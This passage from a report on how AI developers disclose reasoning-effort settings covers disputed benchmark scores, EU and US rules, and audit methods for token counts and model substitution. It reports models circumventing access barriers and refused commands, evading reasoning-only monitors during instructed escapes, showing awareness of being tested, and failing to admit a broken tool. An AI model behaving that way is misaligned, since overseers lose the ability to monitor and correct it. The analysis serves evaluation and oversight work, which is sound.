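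Meta set the same output limit for its own model and three competitors, choosing the highest value any of their developers had used. It tried several system prompts in each area and reported the best result. It allowed 15 minutes per attempt at hacking challenges and said that successful attempts usually finished well before then. A time limit is harder to reproduce than a token limit because a faster server lets a model write more in 15 minutes. Meta acknowledges that it did not retrain the model to remove its safeguards or strengthen harmful abilities, which someone who downloads the model could do.

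Besides system cards, settings may appear in launch posts, where developers often publish their most prominent capability scores. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. The times come from a simulation of response speed. The results show a buyer that Astra is faster and more accurate, but time alone does not measure compute.

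### Why maximum effort is not always the hardest test

In the text of its card, OpenAI reports most of its alignment results at maximum effort. In one test, where a barrier such as an access error blocked the task, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Maximum effort is a sensible choice if more reasoning gives a model more opportunity to misbehave. But Astra's default is "medium", and other results in the card suggest some safety problems are worse at lower settings.

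One such problem concerns monitoring. OpenAI uses a second model to check Astra's reasoning for signs of misconduct. At medium effort, Astra tends to write less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes writes almost none, so the monitor has less to read. When OpenAI told Astra to escape from a restricted environment and hide what it was doing, Astra more often evaded monitors that could see only its reasoning when it ran at lower effort. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every successful escape. A report that covered only maximum effort would make monitoring of Astra's reasoning look more reliable than it is at the default effort.

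Testing at maximum effort also makes alignment results harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max. Longer reasoning may explain part of the increase. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had only three days for testing. Publishing behavioural results at both default and maximum effort would solve much of this problem.

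OpenAI also tested Astra with reasoning switched off, a setting it does not plan to offer. UK AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The result is still useful to an auditor because it suggests how much the model could work out without leaving reasoning for a monitor to read.

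The card includes at least one effort level that customers cannot choose. OpenAI describes the monitor in one set of tests as GPT-5.6 Sol at an effort "between high and x-high". To repeat the test, an outsider would need either a number for that level or access to OpenAI's internal control.

### Corrections after publication

Developers sometimes report their own settings incorrectly. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that two days later the company corrected the effort level for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". The original entry wrongly implied that the model did best with the most reasoning. The correction is consistent with Anthropic's recommendation to use "low" and "medium" broadly for Opus 5, as reported in The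 Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*.

Anthropic made a larger correction to the card for Claude Opus 4.8. The *System Card* (2026) first gave the limit in one test as 1 million tokens. Six days later, Anthropic changed this to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who had used the first version to compare Opus 4.8 with another model at 1 million tokens would unknowingly have made an unfair comparison.

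Anthropic's correction of its score on BrowseComp, a web-search test, shows that later checks may not cover every configuration. Reviewers found 11 cases in which a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved problems in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. According to its *System Card*, Anthropic rechecked only the highest-scoring configuration of the single-agent version. This was reasonable for checking the headline result, but it left the scores for other configurations less certain.

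OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench because of a "misconfiguration". Its note does not specify which setting was wrong. OpenAI also updated several alignment tests within three weeks of the card's publication. In the new version of one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refused command in 7.3% of runs at maximum effort, compared with 5% in the original. The effort label was the same for both versions, so an auditor citing either figure also needs to identify the test version.

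These corrections are a good sign, since a company can publicly correct a setting only if it has already published it. But they mean that an auditor should save a dated copy of any card used as evidence.

### Three disputes about published scores

The best-known dispute began on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath. No other model had passed 2% at the time. OpenAI attributed the result at launch to aggressive use of test-time compute but did not give a token budget. After the public release in April 2025, Epoch AI tested o3 and measured about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more compute or a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290 between the two tests. An OpenAI employee replied that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday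 use.

The same announcement included results on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark from ARC Prize, for which ARC Prize published much more about the compute. An early version of o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much compute. The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium when ARC Prize tested it in April. ARC Prize did not report a high-effort score because too many runs failed to finish. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was not the one from December.

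OpenAI had therefore used one name for two different systems. This labelling was ambiguous, and the missing token budget made the ambiguity worse on FrontierMath. The public record does not show that OpenAI planned in December to release a weaker model under the same name. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of either gap came from the change of model and how much from the reduction in compute.

xAI's launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 led to a dispute about an incomplete comparison. xAI reported 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, using the most common of 64 answers to each question. Its chart marked the extra gain from this method with lighter shading, but gave no 64-answer score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. If the chart had compared first answers only, o3-mini-high would have been ahead.

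Voting can make a large difference to accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. With 64 independent answers, the correct one will have a majority about 93% of the time, even if all the wrong answers are identical. Comparing one model's vote with another's first answer is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

OpenAI employees criticised xAI's chart. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. OpenAI had shown 64-answer results for o1, but in comparisons between its own models. The xAI chart is a case of selective disclosure because xAI disclosed its own method but left out the matching figure for OpenAI. The shading was visible on a close look, and it is unknown whether xAI expected readers to miss it.

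Anthropic gave a fuller account when it launched Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, it reported a score of 72.7% in the ordinary setup and 80.2% with parallel attempts. It explained that it rejected attempts that broke existing tests and then used an internal model to choose among the rest. Readers could not reproduce the 7.5-point gain, because Anthropic did not disclose the number of attempts or give access to the internal model.

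### Safety tests of OpenAI's pro modes

Developers also sell parallel compute as a product, and their safety disclosures may not cover it. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduces only GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post about the release, argues that Pro was probably the world's best model for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk and that, as far as its writers knew, it had no safety tests of its own. They believe the same was true of GPT-5.2 Pro, and say that Pro models have lacked separate system cards since at least o3-pro.

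OpenAI published no card for Pro, but it may have run tests without publishing them. Its stated reasoning dates from GPT-5, when it treated the ordinary model's safety results as a proxy for the pro version's because both used the same model.

That argument is weakest for dangerous abilities, since a pro mode is meant to do better on hard problems. *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* gives Pro's price as $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, 12 times the price of GPT-5.4. Epoch AI tested Pro before its release and reported 50% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath and 38% on the hardest tier, according to *GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade*. Pro was therefore available for outside capability testing before launch, but the published safety results covered only the ordinary model.

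The same article reports that GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort also reached 38% on the hardest tier when it had ten attempts at each problem. However, it got credit if any of the ten answers was right, while Pro returned a single answer. A user who could not recognise a correct solution would get much more from Pro, which could matter if they wanted help with a dangerous project.

A pro mode's effect on refusals depends on how it selects an answer. Suppose the ordinary model gives an unsafe answer to 2% of harmful requests, and the pro mode generates eight independent answers to each. The chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, so a mode that returns the answer that looks most helpful could return an unsafe one up to 15% of the time. If the mode returns an answer only when most of the eight agree, the rate falls below one in a million. The ordinary model's 2% is a poor estimate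 in both cases. OpenAI has not published the selection rule, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to how its pro mode works.

An outside evaluator could approximate Pro mode by asking GPT-5.4 Thinking the same question several times and having a model choose the best response. This would give a rough idea of the gain from parallel attempts, but it would not reproduce OpenAI's method, which may use the hidden reasoning as well as the final answers. Testing Pro directly through the API would be better but more expensive.

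OpenAI has since tested a new compute setting separately. In September 2026 it launched dots, agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and have a time budget that guides how long they work. OpenAI repeated several alignment tests with simulated budgets from four minutes to one year. Astra persisted despite a warning in 17.2% of runs with the shortest budget and 15.0% with the longest, close to the 17.4% at maximum effort without a time budget. In a test with a broken search tool, it failed to admit the problem in 2.5–3.3% of runs with a time budget and 1.6% at maximum effort.

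Most of these differences are small, which somewhat supports OpenAI's view that one configuration can stand in for another. OpenAI adds that the one-year setting was very different from anything in Astra's training, and that the model may have done less work there. A comparison of this kind would most directly show whether the ordinary model's results also hold for a pro mode.

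## What standards and laws require

A developer has to disclose a reasoning setting in its system card only if a law, code or contract requires it, either explicitly or through a broader duty that would be hard to meet otherwise. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal obligation, but the information goes to a regulator. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations explicitly names the reasoning setting, but it is only advice. Neither document gives external auditors the right to demand a developer's configuration records.

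### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. A provider that has signed the Code must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts a model on the market.

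Measure 7.3 contains the main reporting duty. The provider must include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model, and how the scores compare "across the evaluation settings". The measure does not mention effort levels or token budgets, but it refers to Appendix 3.2, which gives "adapting test-time compute" as its first example of an elicitation technique. A provider that raised the effort level to get a stronger result could hardly describe its elicitation without giving that level, so the measure strongly implies a duty to disclose it.

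The phrase "evaluation settings" may require more disclosure. If a provider ran a test at both medium and max effort, the natural reading is that it must report how the two scores compare. But the Code does not define the phrase, and a provider could argue that it means the test environment.

Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation to match both what relevant attackers could achieve and the context in which the provider expects people to use the model. This makes it hard for a provider that left every setting at its default to argue that it adapted nothing and so has nothing to describe. The two requirements can call for different settings, since an attacker may choose the highest effort and many attempts, while most customers keep the default. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra left its monitor less reasoning to read at lower effort, which shows why a provider may need to test both.

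The appendix gives no budget for the attacker, but the Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million for one operation. If such a group spent a tenth of that budget on inference, it could afford roughly 10,000 attempts at the $10 per run that UK AISI reported for its cyber tasks. A developer that allowed only ten attempts would need to explain why that was enough.

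Appendix 3.1 also requires tests to be reproducible, which the glossary defines as getting consistent results under the same conditions. Nobody can recreate those conditions without knowing the reasoning setting. One way to show reproducibility is to give the AI Office the test code, the computational environment and the elicitation techniques through a secure channel.

Under Measure 10.1, providers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office on request. The measure does not explicitly require complete logs of every run. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for many more.

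The AI Office may not receive the information before release. If it considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the provider submits an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The interim report does not have to include the account of elicitation, so the Office could have a safety argument for up to three weeks without the settings behind it.

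Signatories need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results, so a provider can comply without publishing any effort levels.

The Code's term "test-time compute" is flexible enough to cover thinking budgets, effort labels, parallel attempts and whatever replaces them. A rule written around thinking budgets would already look dated, since Anthropic and Google have deprecated them in favour of effort labels. The Code also ties the level of detail to the size of the risk and lets smaller companies report less. However, two providers could follow the same wording and submit very different records. The AI Office could largely solve this without changing the Code by publishing a standard form with fields for effort, budgets,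 attempts and harness.

### What outside evaluators receive under the Code

Outside evaluators have weaker guarantees than the AI Office. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one already assessed or the signatory searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

These evaluators should receive adequate access, information, time and other resources. The resources include enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The information includes the model's specifications, system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results, "as appropriate". Reasoning settings are not listed, but under the glossary such lists are not exhaustive, so an evaluator can reasonably argue that the settings should be included. Without them, the compute is less useful, because an evaluator cannot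 test an effort level it does not know exists.

The Code's definition of "appropriate" covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means for access, and they match these standards to their three access levels. They include inference-time settings only in the level for the state of the art, so on their reading a developer could follow best practice without giving an evaluator those settings. An evaluator who wants the settings should therefore make access to them a term of its contract.

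After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable model version on the market, its reasoning where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. It is unclear whether this covers a pro mode or the highest effort level, because the glossary's examples of versions differ in training, tools or safeguards, not in settings. But a provider that gave evaluators only the ordinary mode while selling a much stronger one would be interpreting "most capable" loosely. The measure does not cover a setting reserved for staff, because that setting is not on the market.

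The same measure requires evaluators to follow the provider's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, but that procedure cannot normally let the provider delay or block publication for more than 30 business days. METR had less protection in its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

The "similarly safe" exemption could depend on reasoning settings. To qualify, a model must score no higher than a safe reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. Effort can change scores so much that a new model tested at low effort could easily appear no stronger than an older one tested at max. The Code does not explicitly require equal settings for this comparison, but it does require that the benchmark runs meet its general testing standards, which include strong elicitation, and that providers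 allow for measurement error. A low-effort test would probably breach those standards, but a reviewer could detect this only by asking for both models' settings.

### When settings change after release

Reasoning settings often change during a model's life. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities through an "increase in inference compute". If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. If a developer found that a new pro mode made an existing model much better at hacking, it would probably have to tell the AI Office before releasing the mode.

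The duty depends on the effect of the change. A slightly larger token limit would not trigger it. A lower default effort usually would not either, but it might if it weakened a safeguard such as monitoring of the model's reasoning. Providers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the current model counts as similarly safe.

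A provider can make this rule more precise in advance. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to describe foreseeable conditions under which the safety argument would no longer hold. A provider might write that its conclusion about cyberattacks applies up to 50 million tokens per attempt. If it later offered customers 100 million, it would have to update the report. Providers must also choose trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life, and the Code lists inference compute as one possible basis. A provider could rerun its hacking tests each time it doubled the largest budget available to customers.

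Inference-scaling curves may be reportable too. Measure 7.5 covers information about major changes in the risk landscape, such as scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities. The glossary's definition of a scaling law includes the relationship between performance and inference compute. A developer that found that its model kept improving far beyond the usual inference budget would have good reason to include the curve, though the measure does not require developers to report all such curves.

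### Who must comply with the EU rules

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, and a provider can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its legal obligations.

The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15. According to the Commission's questions and answers, the Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Inference compute does not count towards this threshold. A model with less training could reach similar capabilities by reasoning for longer. The presumption would not cover that model, but the underlying definition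 could, because it concerns capabilities.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

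The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and reports that one group of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives the date as 24 August and adds that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Neither account mentions questions about reasoning settings, though a question about external evaluations could easily lead to them.

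A provider that ignores such a request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials would then have to choose an effort level and budget, like any other tester, and would need a complete list of the available settings to choose well.

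Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expect formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. The expected cases concern agents that broke out of test environments, so they may do little to clarify how much a provider must report about elicitation.

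External auditors have no comparable powers. The Code mentions third-party auditors as one kind of assurance provider in a company's risk management system, but gives them no right to particular records. According to Mondaq, businesses that build on another company's model can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, including in technical documentation, and a well-supported complaint can lead to a formal request. Such a business could report that the model's undocumented settings made the developer's safety claims impossible to assess, but the AI Office would decide whether to act.

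The drafters also warned about the Office's capacity. When they published the Code, they supported a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. Detailed records of effort levels and budgets are useful only if someone with technical knowledge has time to examine them.

### STREAM, AEF-1 and NIST guidance

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is voluntary and aimed at public reports. The summary of its checklist in Reed and colleagues includes several items that help to identify a configuration:

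- the exact model version tested
- the safeguards active during the test
- the elicitation techniques, "in sufficient detail"
- the number of evaluation runs
- results from alternative testing conditions

The checklist explicitly includes the number of runs but not effort levels or token budgets, though a reader who does not know these lacks sufficient detail about elicitation. The standard's scoring guide gives partial credit for a minimum level of information and full credit for additional detail, so a developer can earn some credit for a general account of its methods. If a developer withholds details for security reasons, confirmation by a third party can take their place.

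The item on alternative conditions is the most useful for judging how much a setting matters, because a developer could meet it by reporting a second effort level. It is also the item most open to the objection about cost. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra, covering six effort settings in two harnesses, cost about $360,000. Requiring every developer to test every setting on every benchmark would be wasteful. But recording the settings of a test already run costs almost nothing, and a second run at the default or maximum setting is a reasonable compromise for results that affect a safety decision.

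AEF-1 is a standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". How much access is sufficient depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator measuring a model's maximum ability needs access to its highest effort level and a large token budget, while one checking how often the default product refuses harmful requests may need neither. The condition therefore implies access to the relevant settings without naming them, and does not by itself give the evaluator a record of the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues object that the standard does not specify when each form of access is necessary. A more detailed rule would be easier to check but could force companies to give sensitive access to evaluators who do not need it.

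In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation publish voluntary guidance on testing AI. An auditor can cite this guidance as evidence of good practice, but it creates no right to a developer's records unless a law or contract adopts it.

### The reporting list in OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook has the most explicit list of what to report. It recommends that reports on agent tests identify the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. They should also give the turns, tokens, attempts or retries, running time, inference cost and, where applicable, the expected cost per success.

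OpenAI also recommends explaining why the chosen setup supports the claim and reporting any changes to the harness between evaluations. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the report should describe the score as a lower bound. OpenAI cites UK AISI's tests on simulated networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and performance was still rising.

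A report that followed this list would answer most questions about inference compute. But the list omits the test date and the rule for turning several attempts into one result, so readers might know that a model had ten tries but not whether the score was the best or the average. It also omits whether stronger settings existed that the evaluator could not use.

The playbook is written for outside evaluators, which limits its value to an auditor. OpenAI does not promise to apply the same list to its own system cards, which omit several of these items. The recommendations also make an exception for security and confidentiality concerns, but the playbook does not specify who decides whether a concern is valid. The exception would be better if it required evaluators to mark each withheld item, so that readers could distinguish a confidential token budget from one that nobody recorded.

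OpenAI accepts that the best way to elicit a model's capabilities would be to build a separate harness for every task and system, but calls this impractical. Its list avoids much of the cost problem because it covers what the tester did. An evaluator with little money can honestly report a small budget, as long as its conclusions are equally modest.

### US state laws and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new or substantially modified model, and report how far outside evaluators were involved. As enacted, the law does not mention reasoning settings or token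 budgets, so a summary could comply without including either. The law also gives outside evaluators no right to inspect a developer's records.

SB 53 could still apply to a seriously misleading omission, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer tested its model at low effort and announced that the model could not help with a dangerous task, while knowing that it succeeded at max effort. The state's attorney general might have a case. An ordinary failure to mention the effort level would be much harder to challenge.

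New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their safety tests, which strongly implied a duty to record reasoning settings. The governor signed the act after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the earlier requirement may no longer apply.

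Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code all require developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use, including the use of models available only to staff. They propose a single form of report that would satisfy all three, which a developer would write each time it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This could matter for reasoning settings, since a model that customers can run only at "high" may be much more capable at a level reserved for staff. Adding the highest effort level and token budget available to staff would be a small change to such a report. Maheshwari and colleagues intend some of the most sensitive information, about threats from insiders, mainly for regulators, and a company could disclose these settings in the same way if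 it had good reason to keep them secret.

The Associated Press reported that the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and six technology companies, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it gives auditors no legal right of access. Whether an auditor can see the configuration used in a test depends on the auditor's agreement with the company.

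### The provisions compared

In the table, "explicit" means the text names the item. "Implied" means a developer or evaluator could hardly meet a broader requirement without disclosing the item or giving access to it.

| Instrument | Effort | Budget | Attempts | Harness | Internal-only settings | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: reports to the AI Office | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Unclear | Explicit for material increases in inference compute |
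| EU Code: information for outside evaluators | Implied, "as appropriate" | Implied, "as appropriate" | Implied, "as appropriate" | Implied, "as appropriate" | Unclear before release, none after it | None |
| STREAM: public reports (voluntary) | Implied | Implied | Explicit for the number of runs | Implied | None | None |
| AEF-1: access condition (voluntary) | Implied if the test needs it | Implied if the test needs it | None | Implied if the test needs it | Implied if the test covers them | None |
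| OpenAI's playbook: evaluators' reports (voluntary) | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | None | Explicit for the harness |
| SB 53: public summaries | None | None | None | None | None | New report only for a substantially modified model |

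## How a stated setting can be checked

A developer's claim about a reasoning setting raises three separate questions, and evidence that answers one may be useless for another.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tested model run at the stated setting? | Request logs with reasoning-token counts, or a proof tied to the configuration | A similar score in a repeat test |
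| Did the developer withhold a stronger setting? | Configuration records, logs of the largest internal runs and staff interviews, though none is conclusive | Any number of honest runs at the stated setting |
| Does the public product still run at the tested setting? | Repeated tests through the product itself, and a dated history of its defaults | A test through the API alone |

### Repeating a test at several settings

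An auditor with only ordinary API access can run one set of tasks at every effort level, with the same harness and budget, and see which level reproduces the developer's score. This works well when the levels' scores are far apart, as they were for low and max with GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's Standard harness. Neighbouring levels often have much closer scores, which makes them harder to tell apart.

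Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% at medium effort and 55% at high. The auditor gives each level its own random sample of tasks, with one attempt per task and independent outcomes. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The usual approximation for the number of tasks per level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

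where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the chance of detection. Here n = 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 tasks per level. With 100 tasks per level, the auditor would detect the difference only about 11% of the time.

Using the same tasks at both levels is more efficient, because the comparison then depends only on tasks whose outcome changes. If d is the share of such tasks, the approximation becomes

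n = 7.84 × (d − 0.05²) / 0.05²

When Sun, Kwon and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol at high and xhigh effort, the outcome changed on 13 of 89 tasks, or about 15%. At that rate (d = 0.15), the auditor needs about 460 tasks with two runs each, or 920 runs. At the $10 per run that UK AISI reported for its cyber tests, these would cost about $9,200, compared with $31,200 for the 3,120 runs in the first design.

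Many agent benchmarks have 100 tasks or fewer, so an ordinary run could miss a provider reducing reasoning effort enough to lower scores by five points. Testing more often helps only if the auditor allows for false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. A real difference in scores could also have a cause other than reduced effort, such as a new model version or a different hidden prompt.

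### Token counts, cost and response time

Detecting a change of effort usually takes fewer tasks with token counts than with scores. *HireWatch* (2026), a study of whether models comply with US employment law, used token counts to confirm that three models had responded to their thinking budgets. All three reasoned more on average at the high setting than at the low one. The API did not report reasoning tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the researchers measured the length of the returned reasoning text, which rose from 908 to 2,954 characters. Text length is a less direct measure, since Anthropic may return only a summary.

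To see why counts are so sensitive, suppose the natural logarithm of reasoning length has a standard deviation of 1 across tasks. With the same error rates as before and a separate sample of tasks at each level, detecting a threefold change in length takes about 13 tasks per level, and detecting a 20% change takes about 470.

The auditor should compare reasoning tokens rather than total tokens where possible, because total use can stay almost the same when effort rises, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *ScrambleToolBench*. Cost adds little independent evidence, because the provider calculates it from the same counts. Response time is more independent because the auditor can measure it, but it also depends on hardware and server load, so it reveals only large discrepancies. For example, if a provider reports 20,000 reasoning tokens for an answer that took 10 seconds, the auditor should ask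 how the model generated 2,000 tokens per second.

The main weakness of token counts is that the provider reports them. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit for counts of hidden reasoning tokens. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and converts the blocks and their tokens into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then commits to the embeddings with a hash tree, which would expose any later change. The auditor requests a random sample, confirms that it matches the commitment, and uses two small classifiers to judge whether the tokens fit their block and the block fits the answer.

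*CoIn* tests for billing fraud, in which a provider reports more reasoning tokens than the model generated. The test also covers a provider that lowers the reasoning effort and inflates the token count to hide the change. *CoIn* does not test for underreporting, which a developer would use to make a benchmark score seem to have taken less compute.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) introduces PALACE, which estimates the length of hidden reasoning from the question and answer alone. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a dishonest provider can defeat both audits because it controls the evidence they rely on. They recommend hardware attestation, cryptographic proofs or re-running the model independently.

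Providers can also pad visible answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, detect this by sending each question twice, once with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. If the provider already pads its answers, the instruction adds much less text than it normally would. The audit flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. The method does not measure hidden reasoning, but the results show why an auditor should not treat a longer answer as evidence of higher effort.

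### Substituted and changed models

A stated effort level means little if the API serves a different model. The risk is greatest with resellers, which can charge for an expensive model and send requests to a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found evidence of false model claims at some unofficial services. Chen and colleagues cite research that linked 17 such services to 187 academic papers, so the problem can affect published evaluations.

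Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) present the most accurate recent test for substitution in *KBF*. They ask the developer's official API for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions that it answers consistently, even if the answer is wrong. They then put the same questions to a reseller's endpoint (one model as offered by one service) and count the answers that disagree with the official API's. The audit flags the endpoint if there are significantly more disagreements than the official API's own inconsistency could explain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the official API disagreed with its earlier answers on 4.3% of 681 questions, while one reseller's version disagreed on 47.9%. The audit flagged 7 of the 28 reseller endpoints tested.

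*KBF* assumes the official API is correct, so it cannot detect changes made by the developer itself. Fang and colleagues tested it under six configurations that varied the role prompt, temperature (the randomness of the model's word choice) and retrieved documents, but not the reasoning effort. They chose questions whose answers stay stable across configurations, so the method would probably miss a reseller that served the right model at lower effort.

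Substitution can also be harder to detect than these results suggest. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish models from quantised copies, which store their numbers less precisely to save computing, but the classifiers did no better than chance. The paper also describes how a provider could substitute the model for only some requests, or recognise benchmark questions and send those to the genuine model. A provider could similarly run suspected tests at "max" effort and everything else at "medium", so audit questions should look like ordinary traffic.

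Cheap continuous monitoring can show when an API changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" every hour and request one token of output, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. A statistical test compares these probabilities between periods. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across the 189 endpoints they monitored, but could not confirm that any were real. Two of the providers they contacted replied but would not give details.

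This method requires an API that returns probabilities, and only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. It may also miss changes that affect only the length of the output. Changing the effort label would probably shift the first token's probabilities if the label is a line in the system prompt, as in gpt-oss, but they would stay the same if the server only stopped the reasoning earlier. For APIs that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a low-cost alternative.

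| Audit | What it looks for | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | A different model behind a reseller's API | 155 of 155 substitutions | 0 of 16 tests | Up to $0.67 per audit, after setup |
| Sun, Wang and colleagues | Invented reasoning tokens | Up to 94.7%, with three invented tokens for each real one | About 12% and 17% for the two classifiers | Little computing, but the provider must cooperate |
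| Chen and colleagues | Padded visible answers | 85.1% on average | Under 2% | Two requests per question |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Any change in the model or its software | Ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time | Unknown for commercial APIs | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |

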